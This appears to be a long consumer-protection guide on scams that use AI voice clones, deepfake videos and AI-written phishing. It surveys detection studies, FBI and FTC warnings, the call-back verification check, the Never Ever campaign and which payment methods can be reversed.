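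## Spotting AI-generated voices, videos and messages

The FBI has published several lists of flaws that can reveal AI-generated content, and these lists still help people catch crude fakes. But in several recent experiments, people missed about half or more of the fakes, so finding no flaw is weak evidence that a call or message is genuine.

### The flaws on the FBI's lists

The FBI's December 2024 PSA already had a short list of such flaws. In May 2025, the FBI repeated most of the list in an alert about messages impersonating senior US officials, and added small changes in addresses and phone numbers as a warning sign. The ABA Foundation's September 2025 infographic adds other signs, such as odd blinking. The December 2025 alert on fake kidnappings, which Schneier (2025) quotes in *FBI Warns of Fake Video Scams*, describes mistakes in pictures of supposed hostages.

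| What to examine | Possible signs of a fake | FBI texts |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures and video | Distorted hands or feet, irregular faces, odd glasses or jewelry, wrong shadows, watermarks, unnatural movement | December 2024, May 2025, July 2026 |
| Faces on video | Too much or too little blinking, blurry features, strange hair or teeth, sound out of step with the picture | September 2025 |
| Photos of a supposed hostage | Missing tattoos or scars, wrong body proportions | December 2025 |
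| Voices | Lag on the call, unusual tone or choice of words | December 2024, May 2025, July 2026 |
| Addresses, phone numbers and links | Small changes to a familiar name, address or number | May 2025, July 2026 |

The FBI left these signs out of its June guidance but brought them back in its July 2026 PSA on scammers who pose as IC3. In the same PSA, it concedes that AI content is "often difficult to identify" and that a cloned voice and a real one "can sound nearly identical". The bureau is therefore asking people to listen for a difference they may not be able to hear. Machtinger, quoted in The Independent, said even trained people may find AI-made messages convincing.

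The July PSA advises anyone in doubt to contact their security officials or the FBI. This advice is not much use during a phone call, and it doesn't help people who are completely fooled, because they have no doubts.

Unlike the rest of the table, the check in the last row doesn't depend on how good the AI is. A scammer posing as a bank normally has to email from an address the bank doesn't own, however well the message is written. The check fails if the scammer has spoofed the number or taken over a real account.

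### Whether listeners can recognize a clone

A person who answers a call like Deborah Del Mastro's has to judge whether the voice is their relative's and whether it is human at all. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested both judgments in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, using ElevenLabs clones of 220 people.

In the first test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some clips might be synthetic. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker's voice, the median listener judged them to be the same person 83 percent of the time. The figure was 100 percent for two real clips of one speaker and 11 percent for clips of two different people with similar voices.

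In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) ran a larger experiment, with 1,290 listeners and recordings of 100 public figures, and the clones were less convincing. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording of the same speaker to be one person 59 percent of the time. But they judged two real recordings of the same speaker to be one person only 69 percent of the time, perhaps because a voice changes from one interview to the next. A real relative who is ill or crying may sound wrong too.

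The second test by Barrington and colleagues was harder. Another 300 listeners heard clips one at a time, half of them clones, and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8 percent of the clones and 67.4 percent of the real voices, when guessing would have given 50 percent for each.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, got results closer to guessing. They ran three experiments with 50 listeners each. When listeners heard only real voices and clones, they called 58 percent of the clones and 62 percent of the real voices human. When the researchers added synthetic voices that imitated no particular person, the figures were 70 and 72 percent. One likely reason for the difference from the American study is that Lavan's team removed breaths and other noises from every recording, which took away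 some of the clues.

The real recordings were the same in all three experiments. Listeners judged 81 percent of them to be human when the only fakes were generic voices, but 62 percent when the only fakes were clones. Hearing good clones apparently makes people doubt real voices too.

Some clues people use are poor. Listeners in the American study often mentioned background noise, but it made no measurable difference, and the researchers suggest ignoring it. The worst performers cited breathing as often as inflection. Longer clips and unscripted speech were easier to judge. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57 percent for scripted clips and 77 percent for unscripted ones, so the researchers suggest asking the caller open-ended questions.

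This is a sensible idea, but it may work less well against a live voice changer. The clones in the study read from transcripts, whereas a scammer talking through a voice changer hesitates naturally and can answer questions.

A little practice doesn't seem to help much either. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues played 30 Mandarin speakers about 12 minutes of recordings labeled as human or AI. The listeners' brain responses to the two kinds of speech became more distinct, but the listeners barely got better at telling them apart.

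None of these experiments tested people on the voices of their own families. A mother might do better with her daughter's voice than a volunteer does with a stranger's, because she knows it well. But the volunteers were calm and only had to listen. Barrington's team expects people to be easier to fool in real life, where they pay less attention to the voice.

### How much "it sounded real" is worth

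The second American test provides the two rates needed to work this out. Listeners recognized 60.8 percent of the clones (the hit rate) and mistook 32.6 percent of the real voices for AI (the false-alarm rate).

Suppose a grandfather gets an urgent call for money in his grandson's voice. If we assume that half of all such calls use a cloned voice, a listener with average ability would judge 200 calls as follows.

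| | Sounds like AI | Sounds real |
|---|---|---|
| 100 clones | 61 | 39 |
| 100 real callers | 33 | 67 |

Of the 106 calls that sound real, 39 (37 percent) are clones. By listening carefully, the grandfather has lowered the chance of a fake from 50 percent to 37 percent, which is still far too high to justify sending $5,000. If the voice sounds like AI, the chance rises to 65 percent, which is a reason to worry but not proof.

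The answer depends on how common clones are among such calls. If they make up 90 percent, a call that sounds real still has an 84 percent chance of being fake. Among ordinary calls, perhaps one in a thousand is a clone. A listener would suspect about a third of those callers, which nobody could keep up for long, and more than 99 percent of the suspicions would be wrong.

With Lavan's figures of 70 and 72 percent, judging that a voice sounds real lowers the chance that it is a clone only from 50 percent to 49 percent, so a listener who did that badly would learn almost nothing from how real a voice sounds.

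### Whether viewers can recognize a fake video

People do somewhat better with video, at least when the fakes are made with older methods. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. Each session had 30 silent five-second clips, half of them fake. Viewers caught 74.5 and 69.8 percent of the fakes in two existing collections, which mostly contain swapped or animated faces. They caught only 52.6 percent in a new collection of people speaking in public, where AI had generated the whole scene. They recognized about three-quarters of the real videos in each collection, so the drop came from better fakes, not from viewers becoming more trusting.

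The results also varied widely between generators. Viewers identified 76.5 percent of the videos from Grok Imagine 1.0 as fake, but only 25.2 percent of those in which a model called LTX 2.3 had animated a still picture. They called 24 percent of the real videos fake, about the same rate as for these LTX clips.

Looking for longer didn't clearly help. Viewers could replay each clip up to ten times, and they spent a median of 8.7 seconds on wrong answers and 6.5 seconds on right ones, presumably because the better fakes took more thought.

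Two other studies found that people miss many fakes. In *Synthetic Realities* (2025), Sarfraz, Karim and Kim showed 36 silent clips to 87 people. They were right 60 percent of the time overall but recognized only 43 percent of the videos AI had generated from written descriptions. The clips showed landscapes, history and film scenes rather than callers. Viewers in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) did better, identifying 72 percent of deepfakes and 79 percent of real videos across 780 judgments.

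Still pictures are no easier to judge. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of fake photographs of faces and concludes that untrained people tend to do little better than chance at spotting high-quality fakes. This matters for romance and investment scams, where a profile picture may be the only face a victim sees.

This evidence does not cover live video calls. A scammer who has to move, talk and react at once has less opportunity to hide mistakes than one who sends a finished clip. But a small phone screen and a poor connection also hide a lot, and the connection gives the scammer an excuse for any lag.

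### Whether people click on AI-written messages

Text has no visual details to inspect, such as hands or shadows, so researchers usually measure whether people click on a link. Their experiments concern phishing, especially spear phishing, in which the scammer writes each message for a particular person.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) divided 101 people into four groups. The click rate was 12 percent in the control group, 54 percent for personalized emails by human experts, 54 percent for emails that AI produced alone, and 56 percent when a person helped the AI. With about 25 people per group, small differences are not meaningful, but the gap between the control group and the rest is too large to be chance. The team first released these results in December 2024, so the models tested are now old.

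A much bigger experiment found a smaller effect. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) emailed 7,741 people at a university. A program searched the web for each target's email address, and AI models running on the researchers' own computers turned the results into a profile and then a message. These emails had a click rate of 10.0 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for generic phishing.

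Human-written spear phishing had the highest click rate, 24.2 percent, though only 100 people received it, according to a blog post by the security company Phishing Tackle. Generic emails had similar click rates whether they were written by humans (4.1 percent) or AI (3.7 percent).

The danger of AI-written messages comes from personal details rather than smoother writing. Those details used to take someone an hour and now cost about three cents per email. At that price, a criminal can accept a lower click rate than a human expert would get. Click rates might also be higher outside the experiment. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from one of the institutes involved, notes that the recipients knew they were in a study and had already received security training.

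Personal details also reduce suspicion. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written emails based on public social media posts as more realistic and less suspicious than samples of real phishing. AI-written emails that seemed more personal worried them less. In a pilot study at Brigham Young University, 25 volunteers tried to pick out the AI-written messages from 12 personalized texts and were right about half the time, according to Paubox's *Study finds some staff cannot spot AI written phishing messages* (2026).

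People who click on a link may not go on to hand over their savings. In an experiment closer to the costliest frauds, *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) simulated the long chats that romance scammers use to gain trust. Participants trusted an AI chat partner more than a human one, and 46 percent did what the AI asked, compared with 18 percent for the human. The visual and audio signs on the FBI's lists would not have helped them.

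### Why the signs go out of date

A generator learns by imitating real recordings, so developers can find and correct any flaw that the public can see. Criminals can hide any remaining flaws by making several clips and sending the best one. Lavan's team did much the same for its experiment, replacing any synthetic recording that had audible faults.

Two of the video studies show how quickly viewers' ability to spot AI video can decline. Sarfraz and colleagues used a model from the company Lightricks to animate still pictures, and viewers recognized 79 percent of the clips as AI. The 25 percent result in the later study came from a March 2026 Lightricks model that also animated still pictures. The comparison is rough because the subjects and viewers were different, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large fall.

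Written mistakes have also become a less reliable sign of a scam, as the FBI warned in 2024. Kent State University's *Artificial Intelligence Scams* tells students that bad grammar is now less common in phishing emails. Yet when the Boston Police Department's *BPD Community Alert* passed on the FBI's warning about fake officials, it still told people to look for odd spellings, grammar errors and "AI voice glitches".

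Out-of-date signs can make people too confident. Someone who checks the hands, shadows and blinking and finds nothing wrong may trust a video more than if they had never looked. Some evidence suggests that people misjudge how well they can spot fakes. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, viewers were as confident about deepfakes as about real videos, though they were wrong about the deepfakes more often.

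In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 22 of 24 participants knew what a deepfake was and felt able to detect one. They identified only 23 percent of the better-made deepfakes of people they recognized. The study was very small, and generators may imitate famous people better because more footage of them exists. Still, it suggests that knowing a famous person's face offers little protection against deepfakes of them.

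Better training could in theory keep people up to date, but results from ordinary phishing are discouraging. An eight-month study of UC San Diego Health employees found that those who had just taken the annual security course did no better against simulated phishing than those who had taken it more than a year before, according to the University of Chicago's *New study reveals gaps in common types of cybersecurity training*.

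### The case for keeping the list

Checking for the signs is free, and many scammers use cheap tools or take little care. Even with two of the recent generators in the *DF26* study, viewers caught about three-quarters of the videos. Stopping to examine a picture also delays sending any money, and that delay may be worth more than the examination itself.

A definite flaw is also much stronger evidence than a vague suspicion. The worked example gave weak results partly because listeners suspected a third of the real voices. Hardly any real photographs show a hand with six fingers, so a viewer can be fairly sure that a picture showing one is fake.

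The best signs are probably those that depend on what a family knows. A picture generated from a few public photographs may look realistic but leave out a scar on the shoulder. The grandmother who noticed the missing "Beth" in "Gramma Beth" was checking word choice, as the FBI advises. According to the December 2025 alert, some scammers send their pictures as timed messages so that the family has little chance to study them.

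The FBI could improve its list by adding that a message without flaws may still be fake. It does admit that AI is hard to identify, but it does not tell people what to conclude when they find no flaws.

### Automatic detectors

Software can sometimes find traces that people cannot see. Three of the detectors that Shykula and colleagues tested did fairly well on the LTX clips that fooled most viewers, scoring between 79 and 84. The score is the percentage chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, so guessing would score 50.

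Across the whole new collection, however, the nine detectors scored between 44 and 70, compared with between 76 and 94 on one of the older collections. They had been trained on an earlier set of manipulated faces, and that training had gone out of date. Retraining the best of them on videos from one new generator raised its average score from 76 to 82 on part of the collection, but retraining it on videos from a different generator lowered the score to 72. These were research programs for video, so the scores don't show how well a detector on a phone would handle a cloned voice.

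*Cross-model evaluation of phishing detectors against LLM-generated emails* describes earlier work in which phishing emails written by the AI model GPT-4o got past major spam filters. It also reports that a program using 47 features of writing style could tell AI-written phishing from legitimate email with 96 percent accuracy. But as more honest people write their emails with AI, a filter that mainly detects AI's style will become less useful.

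Tang and Groh warn that a bank's voice login, if trained only to recognize speakers, would probably accept a clone of a customer's voice and let a criminal into the account. The FBI described this kind of break-in in 2024.

Phone calls are particularly hard because the warning has to come while the caller is still talking. Barrington's team notes that most detection methods work on finished recordings, and that monitoring live calls raises serious privacy concerns. A live detector would also need to raise very few false alarms. Suppose it caught 95 percent of clones and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of real callers. If one call in a thousand were a clone, more than 90 percent of its warnings would still be false, and many people would soon switch it off.

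## Checking who is really calling

A second phone call usually settles whether a caller is genuine, which listening closely rarely does. The call-back check means ending the contact and reaching the supposed person or office through a number or address found independently. It has four steps.

1. End the contact. Hang up or stop replying. "I'll call you right back" is explanation enough.
2. Find a number independently. Good places to look are the phone's saved contacts, the back of a bank card, an old bill, or an official website whose address you type in yourself.
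3. Call that number and ask whether the story is true.
4. Only then decide whether to pay, share information or do anything else the caller wanted.

The FBI gave much the same advice in its May 2025 alert about scammers posing as senior officials, but it told people to research the number that had contacted them before finding another one to call. Researching the number can do harm if people stop there, because the scammer may have spoofed a real agency's number.

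### Why a second call works

A scammer can control how a voice sounds, what a video shows and which number appears on the screen, but normally can't control who answers when the victim dials the real number. The check therefore works as well against a perfect imitation as against a clumsy one.

Caller ID doesn't prove who is calling, because a scammer can change the number it displays. News 5 Cleveland's *Deceptive phone call costs local woman her life savings* describes a 45-year-old woman who looked up a number that kept calling her. The search results listed it as the organized crime bureau of the Columbus police, so she answered, and she lost nearly $200,000. The number was probably genuine, so if she had hung up and dialed it, she would have reached the police instead of the scammer.

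Phone companies are trying to make caller ID more trustworthy by authenticating calls and labeling suspicious ones. A trade group executive described this work to federal officials in June and said it has to be combined with public education, according to the Elder Justice Coordinating Council's *EJCC Meeting Summary* (2026). The council brings together 17 federal agencies that deal with abuse and fraud against older people.

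The check can fail if a criminal has taken over the real person's phone number (a SIM swap). This seems to be rare, as the FBI reported only 971 complaints about it to IC3 in 2025.

If the caller is genuine, the check takes a few minutes and may cause some embarrassment. Moneywise's *A mom sent $5,400 to scammers who cloned her daughter's voice* quotes Henry Ajder, an expert on AI-generated media, who thinks it is much better to have a relative laugh at you for suspecting a robot than to end up running to a cash machine.

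### A relative in danger

Deborah Del Mastro's case, which featured in much of the June coverage, shows how much one call can settle. Del Mastro gave a full account in *The Worst Day of My Life* (2026) for the Senate Aging Committee's 29 July hearing, *The AI Deception Machine* (2026).

A man phoned Del Mastro at 10:22 a.m. on 14 May and put on a crying voice that she recognized as her daughter Sarah's. He told her that Sarah had witnessed a drug deal and that his boss, a cartel leader, wanted $20,000. Del Mastro kept the man on the line as she left the house, and she mouthed "she's been kidnapped!" to her husband on the way out.

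Over the next five and a half hours, the couple sent four payments to Mexico, of $2,000, $500, $1,700 and $1,200. The man claimed there was a problem with the first payment, threatened to sell Sarah, and bargained over the last sum when they could not raise $2,000. About four hours in, they heard Sarah's voice again, saying she was sorry and loved her mother. Both times the voice said very little, so the scammers could have prepared the clips in advance.

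When the scammer had been through both parents' bank accounts and the money ran out, he said he had released Sarah outside a Walmart and told Del Mastro to call her. Sarah answered from work, which exposed the scam.

Del Mastro, a Navy veteran, describes herself as usually very good in a crisis, but she "totally, totally believed" the man (Leib, 2026, *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice*). People who are confident they would stay calm should probably not rely on that confidence.

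The FBI's December alert, *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025), describes fake kidnappers who take a photo from social media, alter it to look like proof that they are holding the person, and text it to the family with a ransom demand. The FBI advises families to save a screenshot and always try to reach the person before considering any payment. Schneier guesses that the scam rarely succeeds and that criminals will therefore automate it. If he is right, many more families will receive such pictures.

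The check is harder when the relative doesn't answer. Moneywise suggests that if the caller is a scammer, the relative either won't pick up or will expose the scam, but somebody in real trouble may not pick up either, so silence is not a reliable sign of fraud. It is safer to try the relative's workplace, partner or roommate, and to call the police from another phone if nobody can find them. *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI* (Quigley, 2026) reports that Del Mastro's family now shares locations through their phones, which gives them another way to check. A family code word can also help while the caller is still on the line.

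The FBI warns that scammers contact people who have posted online about a missing person. These families can't check a ransom demand by calling their relative, so they should take any demand to the police already handling the case.

### An official

Scammers who pose as police or government officials account for much larger reported losses. In its September 2026 PSA, the FBI counted nearly 61,000 complaints about them between January 2025 and July 2026, with losses of more than $1.6 billion.

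MeriTalk (2026) reported that IC3 received 32,424 complaints about government impersonation in 2025, up from 17,367 in 2024. If the PSA counts complaints the same way, about 28,600 more arrived in the first seven months of 2026, or roughly 4,100 a month, compared with 2,700 a month in 2025.

In most of these scams, the caller accuses the victim of a crime and demands money to drop the charges or to help catch the "real" criminals. Other callers claim that the victim has missed jury duty or a court date. The FBI received 6,833 complaints of this kind, with losses of nearly $36 million, or about $5,300 each. Callers also tell medical practitioners that their license has expired or that someone has used it in a crime.

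The losses per complaint are far higher when scammers pose as foreign police or diplomats and target immigrants, foreign nationals or international students. The FBI received only 1,809 such complaints, but the losses exceeded $140 million, or about $77,000 per complaint. The scammers threaten extradition or the loss of a passport, and some wear fake uniforms and sit in mock government offices. The FBI acknowledges that such threats are hard to verify because they involve unknown officials overseas. Calling the country's embassy on the number listed on its own website is probably the best check available.

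According to the PSA, officials never phone or text to demand money or request personal information, and they never ask for payment by prepaid card, cryptocurrency or courier. The rule about personal information is probably too broad, since an office handling someone's application may well call with a question. The call-back check works in that case too, because the office will have a record of the application.

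The FBI also suggests asking for the caller's credentials, but these are useless until the agency confirms them. In May 2026 the Department of Justice warned about callers in Ohio who introduced themselves as "Prosecutor Dominick Gerace". Gerace is a real federal prosecutor, so anyone who searched for the name would have found him. Scammers also supply real job titles, badge numbers and office addresses.

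A call to an FBI field office might also have protected a 93-year-old Ohio woman whose case The Independent reported. She lost $1.5 million after a fake FBI official told her to move her savings into cryptocurrency machines to keep the money safe.

### A bank

A warning from a bank is more believable than a call from a cartel, because real banks do phone customers about suspicious payments. According to the FTC (2026), some of the most costly impostor scams begin with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name. Victims then move money to "protect" it, often with no limit on their losses except how much they have.

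In one version of the scam, a fake bank employee reports suspicious activity and then transfers the customer to a fake federal agent, who explains where to move the money. The Elder Justice Coordinating Council's *Avoid Imposters*, a set of publicity materials, describes fake agents who propose a "government account", a cryptocurrency machine or a courier who collects cash or gold. In a similar case in 2026, an elderly Illinois couple withdrew $18,400 in cash after a caller posing as an FBI agent told them he was investigating suspicious activity at their bank, according to KSL's *Elderly couple loses life savings to scammer posing as FBI agent*. The scam involved trips to two bank branches and a courier in a black SUV.

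Other callers want the customer's login. In a script Moneywise takes from an FBI warning, the caller claims that someone has used the account to buy guns, and then someone posing as a police officer asks for the login details. The FBI calls the result account takeover. It received about 4,700 complaints of this in 2025, with losses averaging about $76,500.

The number on the back of the card is the best one to call. If the alert is real, the bank's staff can see it on the account and deal with it during the same call. A customer who has already given away a password or login code should say so first.

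### A manager or supplier

In business email compromise, a scammer may email an employee to request an urgent transfer or give new bank details for a supplier. The FBI notes that criminals can also use a cloned voice to request a wire payment. An employee who doubts the email may take a follow-up call from the "boss" as confirmation, but the call comes from the same unverified source.

Replying to the email doesn't help either, because the reply may go to the criminal. The employee should call the executive on the number in the company directory, or the supplier on a number from an old contract, since the new invoice may give a false phone number as well as a false account number.

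This is the one setting where an organization can make the check compulsory. If a company requires a call before anyone changes a supplier's bank details, the clerk doesn't have to decide whether the message looks suspicious or find the courage to question the chief executive. Real executives and suppliers will also come to expect the call.

### How much of the loss involves AI

Most published totals for impostor fraud cover scams of every kind, with or without AI. The table gives the FBI's figures for 2025.

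| Impostor | Number to call | Total reported loss | Loss in AI-related complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative in danger | The relative's usual number | No separate total | Just over $5 million for "distress" scams, possibly including cases without AI |
| Official | The agency's published number | $797.9 million | $7.1 million (0.9%) |
| Bank | The back of the card | $359.7 million for account takeover | Not published |
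| Manager or supplier | The company directory or an old contract | $3.05 billion | $30.3 million (1.0%) |

The FTC doesn't give a figure for AI scams among the reports it receives. People reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. Nearly $1 billion of this went to fake businesses, with fake banks taking the most, and about $920 million went to fake officials.

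The FTC received more than 375,000 reports about fake officials, over eleven times as many as IC3. The average loss was about $2,400, compared with $24,600 at IC3. People probably tell the FTC about small losses and failed attempts, and turn to the FBI when they have lost a lot. Some will have reported to both, so adding the two totals would count their losses twice.

Like the $893 million total, the AI shares are probably too low. But in some very costly impersonations, the scammers didn't need to show a convincing face. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona woman loses $4.3M in elaborate cryptocurrency scam, deputies say* describes a victim who attended online meetings with fake FBI officials who kept their cameras off. A check that also works when no AI is involved is therefore more useful than one would conclude from the small AI figures alone.

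### How scammers defeat the check

The simplest way for scammers to stop victims from calling back is to keep them on the line. Del Mastro's caller told her to bring a phone charger, saying she would never see Sarah again if they lost touch. He made her leave the phone on inside stores so he could listen. The FBI reports that fake officials also keep victims on the phone for the whole scam.

The best response is to hang up anyway. Someone too frightened to do so can use a second phone, or pass a note to a store clerk or bank teller. Staff may not step in unless someone tells them. AARP's *How a Connecticut Woman Lost $165,000 in an FBI Impersonation Scam* describes a 78-year-old whose bank saw nothing suspicious in her large cash withdrawals. Del Mastro's husband joined her partway through the ordeal, and a text to Sarah from another phone would probably have ended it. That option is much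 easier to see afterwards. Fran Bates, who fed cash into a bitcoin machine as a caller guided her, told Good Morning America that people who hear such a call wonder why the victim doesn't realize what is happening, but that the scammers "have you right where they want you."

Fake officials often order victims not to tell their family, their bank or the police, which keeps away people who might suggest checking the caller's identity. The Arizona woman's callers claimed to have her under digital surveillance and threatened severe consequences if she spoke to anyone. A real investigator would have no reason to forbid a call to the agency's own switchboard, so an order to keep quiet is a good reason to call it. Telling a friend or relative the whole story also helps, because they haven't spent hours listening to the caller.

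Some scammers want the victim to call a number they control. A 78-year-old woman in Westlake, Ohio, called an "Apple Security" number shown in a pop-up on her computer. The man who answered claimed to be an FBI agent, and she lost almost $200,000 in gold, WHIO-TV reported. An 80-year-old woman in Kettering, Ohio, who was having trouble with her Google account called a number she believed was Google's, according to the Dayton Daily News. The man who answered gave her a name and an employee ID number.

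Both women placed the call themselves, which may have made it feel safe. The number has to come from somewhere the scammer couldn't have put it, which rules out pop-ups, texts, emails and voicemail messages. Search results are risky too, since the FTC lists them among the places where impostors find victims. The person offering to transfer a call also chooses where it goes, so a customer whose "bank" offers to connect them to the FBI should hang up and find the bureau's number separately.

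A hijacked account is the hardest trick to notice, because the message comes from the right address and may continue an old conversation. The FBI's May 2025 alert describes criminals who break into one person's account and then use it to approach that person's contacts. Asking "is this really you?" in the same chat is useless, since the criminal will answer. The recipient has to check through another channel, preferably with a voice call to a number saved long before. When a friend writes from a new number or app, the FBI likewise advises confirming the new details through a channel already known to be genuine.

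### The "Never Ever" campaign

A federal campaign about impostors, "Never Ever", took place from 15 to 26 June 2026, but the FBI didn't lead it. The FTC, the Justice Department and the Department of Health and Human Services ran it with the other agencies on the Elder Justice Coordinating Council. The American Bankers Association, Google, Microsoft and the phone industry group USTelecom also took part.

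The campaign's main message is a set of three things that nobody from the government will ever do, which the Social Security Administration's *World Elder Abuse Awareness Day* (2026) repeats:

- tell people that their money isn't safe and that they must move it to protect it;
- threaten to suspend benefits unless they pay immediately;
- demand payment by payment app, cryptocurrency, wire transfer or gift card.

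The industry groups added that banks never contact customers unexpectedly to ask for passwords or Social Security numbers, or to tell them to move money out of the bank to protect it. The groups also said phone companies never ask for a security code in a high-pressure call.

Much of the FBI's advice relies on people's judgment instead. In May 2025 the bureau told people to "critically evaluate the context and plausibility of the request", and in December it told families to stop and think about whether a kidnapper's claims make sense. But fear impairs that judgment. Del Mastro believed the story that a man with ten pounds of cocaine in his trunk was holding her daughter for a cartel boss.

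Lois Greisman of the FTC told the council that the campaign was meant to give people simple rules they could remember in moments of fear and pressure. GASA's *FTC’s Never EVER Campaign Helps Prevent Elder Financial Abuse* likewise argues that telling people to "be careful" may not help much at such a moment. A flat rule also helps because it concerns what the caller wants, so it doesn't matter how official the caller looks or sounds. The first rule would have been enough to expose the Ohio woman's fake FBI official, and a bank teller or a grandchild could also have applied it for her.

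But a flat rule has to be true, or people will learn to ignore it. The Administration for Community Living's *Join ACL in the Never EVER Campaign* (2026) shortens the message to say that the government will never "demand money", which is false because the government sends tax bills. The three longer rules are better because they name particular threats and methods of payment.

The rules also don't cover relatives or managers. A real daughter may need money in an emergency, and a real supplier may change banks, so a list of forbidden requests wouldn't work for such callers. Instead, the flat rule has to apply to the person receiving the call, who should never send money because of an unexpected request without calling back first.

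There seems to be no published test of whether the campaign has reduced losses. News reports about the Illinois couple appeared in late October, four months after the campaign ended. One case doesn't show that the rules failed, and the couple may never have heard them. But the campaign lasted only two weeks, and people need to know the rules before a scammer calls.

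## Pausing before you pay

Calling back takes a few minutes, and scammers set deadlines to make victims feel they don't have that time. The FBI counters this with the slogan "Take a Beat", asking people to stop and think before they send money or personal information. How much this helps depends on what people do with the time and, if they still pay, on whether anyone can recover the money.

### "Take a Beat"

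The FBI launched its national "Take a Beat" campaign in 2024. The launch text, which Dillon News reprinted, lists "a false sense of urgency or isolation" among scammers' most common tactics. FBI Director Kash Patel repeated the slogan in a holiday warning about AI scams and told people to talk to their families about fraud, according to Deltaplex News' *FBI Warns of Rising Holiday Scams Driven by AI*. The bureau was still using the slogan on 30 November 2026, when the head of its Jacksonville office said "a few extra seconds of caution" can prevent a large loss, as quoted in Newsroom America's *FBI Jacksonville Warns Holiday Shoppers as Scams Cost $503 Million Nationwide* (2026).

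A few seconds is probably too short a pause. That may be enough time to notice an odd web address, but not to hang up, find a number and call a daughter at work.

The June guidance added that people should be most suspicious when someone wants cryptocurrency or gift cards. This is the more useful half of the advice, because no police force, court or bank takes payment in gift cards. Urgency alone doesn't prove much, since real emergencies are often urgent and a real bank may want a quick answer about a strange payment.

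A Wisconsin case had both warning signs. A caller told Sewall, a 63-year-old from Combined Locks, to withdraw cash from her credit union and put it into a cryptocurrency machine at a gas station. He said she had to hurry because a pending payment would go through when businesses opened in China. She did as he asked, and told AARP that in hindsight there were "all kinds of red flags". Her credit union could probably have told her whether any such payment existed.

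### What to do during the pause

The first step is to end the call, since it is hard to think while someone is talking. The person can then compare the caller's story with what they already know. In CBS News' *FBI launches "Take a Beat" campaign to stop holiday scams*, FBI agent Zacharia Baldwin suggests they ask themselves whether they have an account with the bank in question and whether they made the purchases the caller mentions.

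Baldwin also suggests politely asking for a callback number. That is a good way to end the conversation, but the call-back check needs a number that didn't come from the caller.

The next step is to tell somebody. Law enforcement officials recommend contacting a trusted relative or going to a bank or police station in person, according to WJR's *FBI Warns of Growing Scam Targeting Americans* (2026). Going in person takes longer, but a scammer can't fake a bank branch, and an employee there can check the payment and look at the account.

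The person you consult should hear the whole story, including how the caller wants to be paid. "I need to help Sarah" may sound reasonable to a friend, but "I need to help Sarah by buying $2,000 of gift cards" probably won't. If nobody is available, the safest choice is to wait until somebody is.

### Which payments can be reversed

The pause matters most before payments that nobody can take back.

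| Payment method | Can the sender get the money back? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Often, by disputing the charge with the card issuer | The claim is weak if a shop delivered what the buyer ordered |
| Debit card | Sometimes, under the card network's rules | The money has already left the account |
| Bank transfer | Sometimes, if the banks act before the recipient moves the money | A wire can arrive and leave again the same day |
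| Payment app | Rarely, though some services refund certain impostor scams | Payments often arrive within minutes |
| Gift card | Only if the issuer freezes the card before someone spends the balance | Anyone who has the card number and PIN can spend it |
| Cryptocurrency | Rarely, and usually only if it reaches a company willing to freeze it | Nobody can cancel a confirmed transfer |
| Cryptocurrency kiosk | As for other cryptocurrency, though some states require refunds | The machine sends the money straight to the scammer's wallet |
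| Cash | Only if someone intercepts it on the way | There may be no record of who took it |

A victim's protection depends on the last payment method in the chain. Someone who buys gift cards with a credit card and reads the numbers to a scammer is left mostly with the gift cards' weak protection, even though credit cards are well protected. The shop did nothing wrong, so the card issuer has little reason to reverse the charge. The same problem arises when a victim makes a bank transfer to a genuine cryptocurrency exchange and then sends the coins to a scammer.

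Cryptocurrency kiosks look like cash machines and turn banknotes into cryptocurrency. In 2025, IC3 received 13,460 complaints about scams that used these kiosks, with losses of about $389 million, according to the FBI (2026). Complaints rose 23 percent from the year before, and losses rose 58 percent. The average loss was about $28,900, but that includes some money sent through other channels, because the FBI counts the whole loss in any complaint that involves a kiosk.

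### What the law covers

American law treats payments by a thief very differently from payments by the customer. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers debit cards and most electronic payments from personal accounts. A customer who tells the bank within two business days of learning that a card or code was stolen generally loses no more than $50 to unauthorized transfers. After a longer delay, the limit is generally $500. A customer who doesn't report the theft within 60 days after it appears on a statement can lose everything the thief takes from then on.

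These limits don't apply when a scammer persuades the customer to send the money. Suppose a scammer posing as a bank employee wants $3,000 from an account. If the customer reads out a login code and the scammer uses it to make the transfer, the payment is unauthorized. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer finance, has taken the view that giving the code away doesn't change this. If the customer believes the same lie but makes the same $3,000 transfer themselves on the scammer's instructions, the payment counts as authorized and the bank usually owes nothing.

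Most wire transfers fall outside the act. Credit card users have separate rights, including a $50 limit on their liability for unauthorized charges and a right to dispute charges for goods that never arrive. Zelle, a payment network that large American banks own, goes beyond what the law requires. Since 2023, it has made its member banks refund victims of certain impostor scams only.

A victim should still report an authorized payment at once, because the bank may be able to freeze it.

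### Whether warnings and training work

Fraud education seems to work for a while. In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2022) gave some members of an American online panel a short video or text about investment fraud. Those people were less willing than a control group to invest in fraudulent offers. The effect lasted at least three months, but it lasted six months only in people who received a reminder. Judging an offer in a survey is also much easier than refusing someone who claims to be holding your child.

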